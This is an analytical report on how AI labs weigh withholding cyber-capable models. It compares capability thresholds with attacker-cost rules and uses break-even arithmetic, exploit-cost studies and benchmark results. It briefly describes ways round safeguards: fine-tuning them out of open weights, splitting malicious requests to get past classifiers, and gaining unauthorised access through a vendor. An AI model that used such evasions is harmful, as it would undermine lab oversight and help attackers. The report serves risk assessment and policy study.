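# Attacker costs and the decision to withhold AI capabilities

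## What AI labs can withhold and how they can decide

For each new model, an AI lab (a company or institute that trains large AI models) has to decide who may use it, for what purposes and from what date. Labs usually let everyone use a new model immediately for almost any purpose. But models that write and repair software well also tend to be good at breaking into it, and in 2026 some labs restricted or delayed releases for that reason. In April the American company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, most of which build or maintain important software, instead of offering it to the public, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the public download of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

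A lab can defend a decision to withhold a capability by pointing to what the model can do, or to how much cheaper, faster or easier the model makes an attack compared with the tools attackers already have. The two arguments often support the same decision, but when they don't, the lab has to know which one it believes.

### What a lab can hold back

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A lab can keep the file on its own computers and answer customers' requests over the internet, or it can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

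Withholding the weights matters most because publishing them is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, points out that a lab can open a closed model at any later date but nobody can recall it afterwards. After publication, the lab cannot watch for abuse, close accounts or screen what people type. The model keeps the safeguards it was trained with, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that may need only a small number of examples. Most users would not know how to do this, but one skilled team can do it and post the altered model for everyone else. However, the framework also notes that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the danger among well-resourced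 attackers.

A lab that keeps the weights can still choose whom to serve. It can withhold general access and reserve the model for its own staff or a few partners. Or it can offer vetted access, releasing the model or one of its abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Vetting is hard to do well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, lists problems including forged credentials, users who change employers and insiders at honest companies. It also notes that small organisations may lack the staff to get through a strict procedure. Limiting access to a few partners can fail too. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

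A lab can also withhold a single ability and release the rest of the model. The most thorough way is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. Users can still supply the missing knowledge by giving the model documents or a search tool. Filtering also looks less promising for hacking than for, say, pathogen recipes, because finding a bug to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to exploit it. Z.ai reports on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up the later stage of training. The Frontier Model Forum describes techniques for removing cyber abilities from a model as largely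 experimental.

Labs mostly leave a risky ability in the model and block its use. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and vetted security teams and life scientists get Mythos. An attacker may still get past a classifier by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking pieces. The arrangement also depends on the lab running the model itself, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

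Finally, a lab can delay a release or stage it, giving access to a small group first and to wider groups later. Just Security is right that restricting Mythos "only buys time", because competitors tend to match a leading model within months. How useful that time is depends on what defenders manage to do with it, and explaining that requires some background on how attacks work.

### How an attack works and what it costs

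All large programs contain flaws. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow, such as reading a customer database or taking control of a server. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. (The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines *zero day attack* as an attack that uses such a flaw.) Once somebody has disclosed or fixed the flaw, it is called an N-day, and attackers can still use it on any machine whose owner has not installed the update. N-days are generally easier to exploit, because attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

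The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, which Just Security says is usually weeks to months. A head start for defenders helps much less than it seems to if it is shorter than this gap. Suppose a lab gives defenders a new model two weeks early, and they find and fix a hundred flaws in that time. If users take two months to install the fixes, most of the flaws will still be open on most machines when the model becomes public, and attackers can use the published fixes to find them.

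An exploit is also only one part of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, divides an attack into seven standard stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious code (weaponization) and gets it to the victim, for example by email (delivery). The code then triggers the flaw (exploitation) and installs something that stays on the machine (installation). The attacker uses this to send instructions (command and control) and finally carries out the goal of the attack, such as stealing files or locking them for ransom (actions on objectives). The bottleneck, the stage whose cost or difficulty does most to stop attackers, varies with the kind of attack, and making any other stage cheaper or easier may change very little.

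Attackers spend expertise, time, computing power and money. Some of this is a fixed cost, typically building an exploit, which they incur once however many targets they attack. The rest is per-target cost, such as delivery and extortion, which they incur again for each victim. The attacker cost curve shows how the chance or scale of success relates to what an attacker spends. Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply a person does a task with an AI model than without it.

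When an attacker uses AI, part of the cost is the price of tokens, the fragments of text, each about the size of a short word, that models read and write. Labs charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for what the model writes than for what it reads. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3 at launch. At these rates, a job in which the model reads 20 million tokens of code and writes 2 million costs $750 per attempt on Mythos Preview, $240 on Mythos 5.2 and about $37 on GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 succeeded once in fifty attempts and Mythos Preview once in two, GLM-5.3 would cost more per working exploit.

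### Two rules for deciding

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a lab must add safeguards or hold a model back. For example, the lab may ask whether the model can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network without human help, or bring a beginner up to the level of a professional. If it can, the safeguards apply regardless of what else is on the market.

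A capability threshold fixed in advance has several advantages. The lab can test its own model before release without knowing what criminals own or how they spend their money. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members mostly use such thresholds for cyber risk, prefers them for similar reasons. An ability is easier to measure than the probability of a disaster, and it tracks risk better than the amount of computing used in training. A fixed threshold is also harder to move when a competitor has just released something. If every lab instead compares its new model only with the latest ones already out, each release can look like a small step while the total danger keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls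 it a slippery slope and singles out open-weight releases, which is reasonable because nobody can undo them.

Under a marginal-cost rule, the lab instead asks how much cheaper, faster or easier the model makes an attack than existing means do. The reasoning is that an ability harms nobody until someone uses it, and many possible attacks never happen because they take too much effort. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 percent of discovered flaws. If a release doesn't change any attacker's costs, it is hard to see how it could cause additional attacks, and withholding it still takes a tool away from defenders. Rodriguez and colleagues see the main cyber risk of advanced AI as a collapse in costs at the stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill, such as finding a zero-day, which can take experts months.

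The rule is closely related to two other ideas, the baseline and marginal risk. The baseline is the set of existing tools and models with which the lab compares its own. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what would happen with tools already available, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) made the term into a framework for open models. A fall in cost is evidence of marginal risk, but the added harm may still be small if hardly anyone wants to carry out the cheaper attack. For a similar reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that labs state added risk in absolute terms. A 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks.

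The rules can lead to different decisions, as an invented case shows. A criminal group wants to extort small firms through a flaw in their accounting software. One firm in fifty would pay $10,000, so a target is worth $200 on average. The group can afford the exploit, which a free open-weight model running on rented computers will produce for $3,000. But somebody then has to read each firm's stolen files, work out what would hurt the firm, and bargain with the owner in the owner's language, which costs $250 per target. The group would lose an average of $50 on every firm it attacked, so it doesn't attack.

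Now a lab has two models ready for release. Locksmith finds zero-days in hardened software on its own, and would get the group its exploit for $2,500 instead of $3,000. Clerk fails every difficult hacking test, but it reads files and writes letters so well, and so much more cheaply than anything else available, that it cuts the per-target cost from $250 to $30. Using a capability threshold, the lab withholds Locksmith and releases Clerk. Under the marginal-cost rule, it would have released Locksmith and considered withholding Clerk, because Locksmith would have saved the group only $500 on a scheme that still loses money on every firm. With Clerk, the group clears $170 per target and earns back the $3,000 for its exploit by the eighteenth. Every other gang that had rejected the scheme as unprofitable can now do the same.

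The case makes the marginal-cost rule look better than it would in practice, because everyone in it knows the costs. A real lab would have to find out whether the free alternative to Locksmith can actually replace it. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the security firm AISLE had used openly available models to detect several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE's researchers gave the models only the code they already knew contained the bugs, whereas Mythos had searched whole codebases. That difference may be small for an expert with good tooling, but for a beginner it could be the entire cost of an attack. Locksmith might also matter to attackers other than the extortionists, such as a spy agency, which does not need to profit from each target. The verdict on Clerk is uncomfortable because millions of people would put this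 office assistant to honest use.

Labs' written policies sometimes combine the two rules by defining a dangerous capability partly by comparison with existing means. Amazon's cyber capability threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

### Why cybersecurity has the best cost data

A marginal-cost rule depends on good data, and cybersecurity has more data than any other field in which labs fear misuse, because attacks happen every day and investigators analyze them afterwards. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with detailed timelines of real breaches from the security firm Mandiant. Records like these make it possible to estimate a baseline, meaning the risk without language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates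 this baseline from historical frequencies, past cases and incident reports, with experts checking each scenario, before estimating what the models add. Criminals also buy and sell exploits, stolen passwords and ready-made attack kits, so some stages of an attack have market prices.

Researchers can also run cyberattack experiments without hurting anyone. They can copy a vulnerable system onto an isolated computer, have a model attack it a hundred times, and record the hours, success rate and token cost. Very little of this is possible in biology. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that past cases give little basis for estimating their frequency, and testing every step of an attack would mean making the weapon.

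The cyber figures also have weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the cost of an attack stage is subjective and depends on context, and for part of their analysis they asked experts to estimate the relative costs of the stages of past attacks. Incident records also cover mainly the attacks that somebody noticed. They contain much less information about people who decided an attack was too expensive, and those are the people who would start attacking if a model made it cheaper.

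## How an attacker's costs determine which attacks happen

To work out which abandoned attacks AI might revive, a lab needs a model of the decision to attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, offer a simple one. Their attacker is a competent criminal group that wants to make money and is short of both cash and staff time. For such a group,

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

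Ransomware scores well on this formula because victims pay a lot, almost any machine with files on it is a suitable target, and criminals can get ready-made tools for collecting the ransom. An attack on a program with few users usually scores badly because the attacker has to study the program from scratch however few people use it.

### The break-even point

The "profit per exploit" lumps together several quantities that AI can change separately. Let n be the number of targets, p the chance that an attack on one of them succeeds and pays, and g the gain when it does. Let c be the per-target cost, which the attacker pays whether or not the attack works, and F the fixed cost. Then

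profit = n(pg − c) − F

and the attacker breaks even at n = F / (pg − c) targets.

Suppose an exploit costs $40,000 to build, each target costs $20 to attack, 2 percent of attacks succeed, and a success brings in $3,000. Each target then yields $60 on average and costs $20, which leaves a margin of $40. The group needs 1,000 targets to earn back the exploit. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Margin per target | Targets needed to break even |
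|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 1,000 |
| Fixed cost falls to $20,000 | $40 | 500 |
| Fixed cost falls to $2,000 | $40 | 50 |
| Per-target cost falls to $10 | $50 | 800 |
| Per-target cost falls to zero | $60 | 667 |
| Chance of success doubles to 4 percent | $100 | 400 |

Cutting the fixed cost to $2,000 lowers the break-even point to 50 targets, while halving the per-target cost lowers it only to 800. The first cut is larger, at 95 percent versus 50 percent, but even eliminating the per-target cost would leave the group needing 667 targets to break even.

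This depends on c being much smaller than pg. If each target cost $50 to attack, the margin would be $10 and the group would need 4,000 targets. Halving the fixed cost would then cut that number to 2,000, and halving the per-target cost would cut it to about 1,140. If c is larger than pg, the group loses money on every target, and even a free exploit would not help. The extortionists in the accounting-software example were in this position, so Clerk changed their plans and Locksmith didn't.

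The same comparison of cost and expected benefit determines how good defences have to be. In the game-theory model of *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacking a defended target pays only if the benefit, g, times the chance of getting through exceeds the cost of the attempt, c. Defenders therefore have to block more than 1 − c/g of attempts to make attacking unprofitable. If c is $20 and g is $3,000, that threshold is 99.3 percent. If AI cuts c to $2, the threshold rises to 99.93 percent, so defenders can let through only a tenth as many attacks as before.

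Attackers pay some costs only when an attack succeeds. Criminals who rent ransomware may owe its developer about 20 percent of each ransom, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). In the example, this would lower the gain to $2,400 and raise the break-even point from 1,000 targets to about 1,430. A better language model does not directly reduce that share.

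An attacker can also profit from an unreliable tool. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10 percent of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attack loses only 10 percent of its value. Profit falls by more than that because the costs stay the same. With 2,000 targets, the profit of the group in the example would fall from $40,000 to $28,000, but it would still attack. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) also expect agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to remain profitable at low success rates, as long as each attempt is cheap. In one test by Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5 scanned 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) for $3,476, or $1.22 per target. It succeeded on only 0.07 percent of them but still made a small profit, finding two unknown flaws worth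 $3,694 in simulated thefts.

A profitable attack still might not happen. A gang with enough people for one campaign will pick the one that pays best and leave other profitable ones alone. Zhuo and colleagues argue that for more than a decade this shortage of skilled labour has confined attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic, automated attacks on everybody.

### Rarely used software and tailored extortion

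An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but, as Carlini and colleagues note, nowhere near a thousand times less. Attackers have therefore mostly ignored obscure software. Honest researchers have mostly ignored it too, because they earn little money or credit for finding bugs there, so many easy bugs remain. In the example, a program with 800 users is worth attacking when an exploit costs $2,000 but not when it costs $40,000, however bad the program's code is.

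To test this, Carlini and colleagues took 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in their source code. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. The run cost $270. They considered this too expensive for a real attacker, because the average reward for reporting a comparable flaw to a company with millions of users was $501.

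On another reading of the paper's figures, labour looks like a bigger obstacle than money. Three severe flaws for $270 is $90 each, or 9 cents per user for an extension with 1,000 users. But the model could not yet build and test working exploits, and somebody had to sort the 19 real flaws from 35 false alarms.

The paper's argument concerns both cheap exploits and g, the gain per victim. Ransomware gangs make roughly the same threat to everyone because they can't afford to read each victim's files. Yet many people would pay more to keep one particular email private than to recover their holiday photos.

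Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords. A conventional scanning tool processed the whole collection for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300, but nearly a third of its hits were false. Cheap language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer than 5 percent false. If checking the hits is free, the extra expense pays off once a password is worth more than 40 cents. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact counts, because people rarely email passwords now. The conventional tool also found far fewer passwords when the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the language model did about equally well in every language.

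They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. No keyword search would have found this, because the model had to infer that one woman was his wife from their messages about groceries and errands, and that the other woman was not from other messages. Processing all the mailboxes this way would cost several thousand dollars.

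If using AI to read the 150 mailboxes costs $3,000, for instance, that is $20 per mailbox, compared with one cent for the conventional scan. The attack makes sense only if AI raises the gain per target by more than it raises the cost. If only one mailbox contains a usable secret, its owner would have to pay over $3,000 just to cover the reading. He might also refuse to pay, and the attacker would have broken into the other 149 accounts for nothing. Carlini and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that the attack was too expensive for the time being but would not stay so, because models are getting cheaper relative to human labor.

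### Expertise, time and computing

The costs discussed so far have all been in dollars. Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers can freely exchange time and money, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In practice, attackers can only imperfectly substitute expertise, time and computing power for one another.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), roughly estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. These figures come from security and programming tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At such rates, an attacker can buy the equivalent of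 an hour of skilled work for a few dollars.

Computing replaces expertise best when the attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked. A program that tries to break into a server either gets in or doesn't, so a beginner can leave an agent running and wait for a result. A beginner who receives 54 bug reports, most of them wrong, would struggle to tell which are right, and buying more tokens may only produce more reports. AISI also found that extra computing helped most outside security where an agent could check its own work, while every model soon stopped improving on a test of medical conversations.

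An attacker can shorten the search for a flaw by running a hundred agents at once, but can't make a victim answer a ransom note any faster. Attackers also can't easily buy expertise, because the expert they hire may be a fraud or an undercover police officer.

Expertise also tends to work as a barrier. Someone with half the necessary skill will often get nowhere, whereas someone with half the money can still attack half as many targets. The effect of lowering the barrier therefore depends on how many would-be attackers are just below it. For example, an attack might require five years of experience, which 1,000 willing people have. If a new model reduces the requirement to four years, and only 50 willing people have between four and five, the number of possible attackers grows by 5 percent. A simpler attack might take six months to learn. If a model reduces this to three, and 20,000 hobbyists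 gave up between the third month and the sixth, all of them can now carry out the attack, although the model saved each of them only three months of study.

Experts who were already above the barrier save money and time, and people far below it still fail. A lab would therefore need to know how many willing people are in between. Experiments with human users can measure how much a model helps a person, but neither those experiments nor incident records can be used to count the people in this middle group.

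### Success against computing spent

Researchers have directly measured part of the cost curve for an attacker of fixed skill. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led study, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a hacking agent on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a modest-sized open-weight model. They tested it on 36 puzzles from a security competition for high-school students, each of which requires recovering a hidden piece of text. The basic agent solved 58 percent on the first attempt.

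The researchers then tested how much an attacker could improve on this by using more computing power, without outside knowledge or a stronger model. They let the agent start over after a failure, take more steps per attempt, rewrite its own instructions based on its last failure, and redesign its own procedure. They also retrained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. With a budget of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, the success rate rose by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point, to over 80 percent of the puzzles, for less than $36 in computing costs. Of the five methods, rewriting the instructions worked best.

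The gains shrink as spending grows. For simple retries, the share of tasks solved after k attempts typically follows a curve close to exp(−a·k^(−b)), where a and b are positive and depend on the model and the tasks. If b were 0.5, an agent that started at 58 percent would reach 76 percent after 4 attempts, 87 percent after 16 and 93 percent after 64, so each fourfold increase in spending would add less than the last. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the agent would reach 97 percent after 4 attempts. Real curves are flatter because the agent solves the easy tasks early and spends the rest of its budget on the hard ones.

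Newer curves have a similar shape to the one from a 2024 model on high-school puzzles. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran current models on the 39 challenges of Cybench, which come from harder competitions. The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 percent with a spending limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with a limit of $2.10. Their totals imply that each additional challenge solved under the higher limit cost about four and a half times as much as the average one solved under the lower limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent under the $2.10 limit. Claude Fable 5 solved none because it refused every challenge, so a larger budget would not have helped an attacker using it.

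AISI found in March that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so steady gains require exponentially larger budgets. About 8 percent of its tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A lab that tests only at a low budget can therefore miss successes that an attacker would pay for. Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile, however. The cost per success (the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed) first falls as the budget grows and then rises, because a growing share of the extra tokens goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

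All of this assumes that the attacker can try again. Wei and colleagues separate targets that allow fresh attempts from those where earlier attempts affect later ones. An attacker can take apart a copy of a program on a private computer as often as the budget allows. But a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and a company's security staff may notice the attempt and fix the vulnerability. Against such a target, the attacker has to prepare offline and may get only one attempt. In the Princeton experiments, preparation such as retraining the model or redesigning its procedure took much more computing than simple retries.

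This matters for the profit equation because attackers usually build exploits offline and then use them on live systems, so extra computing should cut the fixed cost more readily than it raises the chance of success against each victim. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, calls computing an "imperfect, but convenient" way to quantify the risk, and the difference between a private copy and a live target explains much of the imperfection.

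### How the curve moves over time

An attacker who can't afford an attack this year can wait for prices to fall. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published an estimate of how fast they are falling (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

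At this rate of decline, the $40,000 exploit would cost about $3,080 a year later if its entire cost were model costs, and the attacker would break even at 77 targets instead of 1,000. Reading an Enron mailbox, which cost $20 in May 2025, would cost about 43 cents eighteen months later, and the attacker would recover the cost of reading all 150 mailboxes if the one compromised employee paid $64.

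Attacks may not get cheaper this fast, because an average over different tests and periods is a weak guide to how fast the cost of any particular step of an attack falls. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, but not hacking, and their rates of decline range from 7-fold to 19-fold per year. Earlier estimates quoted in *The Price of Progress* (2025) differ still more, with annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when that level is first reached, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later.

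A more basic problem is that tokens are only part of the cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) breaks down the cost of finding flaws, mainly from the defender's side. Besides tokens, it includes the computers on which the agent builds and runs the software, and the work of checking and reproducing each report and determining whether anyone could exploit the flaw. An attacker has to pay for most of these too. If tokens made up half of the $40,000, a 13-fold fall in their price would lower the total to about $21,500 and break-even to 538 targets. If they made up a tenth, break-even would still be about 908 targets. Cheap tokens can also raise the other costs by producing many false reports that somebody has to check, though better models may take over the checking and lower that cost too.

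Unlike a benchmark, software also changes from year to year. Once a certain level of hacking ability becomes cheap, defenders can use it to fix the flaws it can find. The attacker then needs a more capable model for the same target, probably a recent and expensive one. This protection is weakest for the obscure programs described above, which may have no maintainer. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions, one developer fixed the problem and the others didn't reply.

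### Attackers who do not maximise profit

The profit equation describes criminals who want money. Carlini and colleagues deliberately leave out attackers with other motives. They mention the Morris worm, an early internet outbreak that they attribute to curiosity, and the 1996 defacement of the US Department of Justice's website, which was ideologically motivated. Governments also break into systems, to steal secrets or disable an opponent's infrastructure. Attackers like these may accept a loss on every target, so they have no break-even point at which to stop.

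States do have budgets, however. A spy agency with $10 million a year for exploits that cost $1 million each can afford ten. If the price falls to $100,000, it can afford a hundred, and may start to use them on journalists or small suppliers that weren't worth $1 million. For a state, then, the more useful measure is how much more it can do with the same money and staff. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models would give states little uplift, because states already had the resources they needed and the models were worse than human experts at finding difficult flaws. The argument about resources still has some force, but the argument about ability is now much weaker because models such as Mythos find zero-days in major software.

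The equation also leaves out the damage to everyone except the attacker. This is tolerable for ordinary extortion, where more profitable attacks usually mean more victims, but not when a few rare disasters account for most of the expected harm. Suppose extortionists carry out 1,000 attacks a year that do $10,000 of damage each, or $10 million in total, and there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody causes $1 billion of damage by shutting down a power grid. The expected damage from the grid attack is $20 million a year. Raising its probability from 2 to 3 percent adds as much expected damage as doubling the number of extortions, and a single new attacker, who may make no money from the attack, could be enough to raise it that much.

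Biological attacks are an extreme case. A group that wants to start an epidemic needs to succeed only once, so it cannot spread its fixed cost over many targets, and it would not care about breaking even. A lower cost matters here if it makes the attack feasible for one more willing group, and the profit equation does not help estimate how likely that is.

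## Which parts of a cyberattack AI has made cheaper

To apply the profit equation to a new model, a lab must know which attacker costs it lowers. So far, AI has most clearly lowered the cost of building exploits. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Epoch AI used models to turn published security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each, a job that used to take specialists weeks. Few comparable prices exist for the other stages, which probably now make up most of the cost of many attacks.

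### Google DeepMind's framework

In their 2025 study for Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring such savings the way a statistics office measures inflation. Just as the office tracks the price of a basket of food, rent and other goods, they wanted to track the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as models improve.

In the first of the framework's four stages, the researchers chose a basket of seven attack types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They drew on the 12,000 recorded attempts to misuse AI, along with breach reports and a public database of major incidents. The seven types include phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files), malware such as ransomware, and zero-day attacks. The 12,000 cases show what attackers wanted AI for, from studying a target's staff to sorting through stolen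 documents, but not how much time or money it saved.

The second stage is to find the bottlenecks. Ten of Google's security experts estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. The estimates assumed a Google specialist of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted working days into money at $500,000 a year and counted any stage of an attack that took at least 10 percent of the total as a bottleneck. Weaponization, the preparation of malicious code, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. On average it took 36 percent of the total and cost about $207,000, or five months of the specialist's pay. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks, at an average of 19 percent and about $45,000.

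A single attack can change these averages a lot. The last stage, actions on objectives, cost an average of $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign in the sample and $16,500 without it. The researchers also chose the thirteen attacks for their severity, so the shares may be quite different for ordinary crime.

The third stage is to test models on the bottlenecks. Ideally, a test would compare a model's speed and success rate with those of people working without AI, and check how much skill the user needs and whether the model can repeat the task on many targets. Rodriguez and colleagues first tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking puzzles from the company Pattern Labs, and it solved 11. It succeeded 40 percent of the time on puzzles about hiding an attacker's tracks but only about 6 percent of the time on exploiting flaws, and they concluded that it could not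 give attackers any breakthrough ability. Newer models have since surpassed that result, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws.

The fourth stage is a "cost differential score", which would show how far a model lowers attackers' costs across the basket. The study has a chart that shades each stage of each type of attack by how much AI might reduce its cost, but it gives no score in dollars. All its dollar figures are for attacks without AI, so a lab could use them as a baseline but would have to find the costs of attacks with AI elsewhere.

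A score based on a fixed basket of attacks would also tend to understate the change. Attackers can do more of whatever has become cheap, just as shoppers buy more of it, so last year's mix gives too little weight to the attacks AI has just made affordable. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket, but this helps only after the new attacks appear in the records.

### How much one cheaper stage saves

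The bottleneck analysis is still the most useful part of the framework, because a large saving at one stage can reduce the total cost of an attack only slightly. In an invented example, an attack costs $100,000, including $25,000 for monetisation, which means turning access into money, for example through extortion. The table shows what happens if AI makes either the exploit or the reconnaissance 95 percent cheaper.

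| Stage | Without AI | Cheaper exploit | Cheaper reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $5,000 | $5,000 | $250 |
| Exploit | $60,000 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Delivery | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Monetisation | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $43,000 | $95,250 |

The cheaper exploit saves the attacker more than half the cost of the attack, while the cheaper reconnaissance saves less than 5 percent, too little to change most attackers' plans. But even the first model, which makes the exploit 20 times cheaper, makes the whole attack only 2.3 times cheaper. A free exploit would make it 2.5 times cheaper, because the other stages would still cost $40,000.

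Once the exploit costs $3,000, monetisation is the main bottleneck, at 58 percent of the total cost. Cutting the exploit's cost by another 95 percent would save $2,850, whereas halving the cost of monetisation would save $12,500. A lab that still tested its models only for exploit writing would overlook the attacker's largest cost. Reconnaissance still costs $5,000, but that is now 12 percent of the $43,000 total, so it has also become a bottleneck under DeepMind's 10 percent rule.

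The share of an attack's cost that a cheaper exploit saves also depends on the number of targets. Suppose the $100,000 attack has 500 targets and everything except the exploit is a per-target cost, at $80 each. With only 50 targets, the attack would cost $64,000, and the cheaper exploit would reduce this to $7,000. With 5,000 targets, it would cost $460,000, and the same exploit would reduce this to $403,000. The saving is $57,000 in every case, which is 89 percent of the small campaign's cost but only 12 percent of the large one's.

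A lack of expertise can prevent an attack entirely, but the analysis so far treats bottlenecks only as expenses. A model that writes the exploit saves a professional $57,000, and it may also let an amateur carry out an attack that was previously beyond their ability. DeepMind's survey can't measure this second effect because it assumes throughout that a competent Google employee is doing the work.

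### From a published fix to a working exploit

The best measurements of the exploit stage come from Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well the company's models could exploit flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards for the tests.

The first test used 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of most web pages. For each fix, the model received the changed code and copies of the software from before and after the change. It had no internet access and could not see the confidential notes on the flaw held by Mozilla, the organisation that makes Firefox. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which proves that it has found the right flaw and can trigger it. Because a crash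 alone is of little use to an attacker, the model then had to turn it into an exploit that read a secret from a file the software should not have been able to reach. It had three attempts at each step, with up to three million tokens per attempt.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The model had to crash the machine and then go from an ordinary user's limited rights to full control of the system.

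| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashes, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: full control | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.8, the strongest publicly available model in the study, came close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes. Some older models also did reasonably well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, crashed Windows through 13 of the 21 flaws. But the older models produced at most one Firefox exploit each, and none gained full control of Windows. A lab that tested only for crashes would have seen steady progress from one model to the next and missed the sudden fall in the cost of developing working exploits, the step that matters to attackers.

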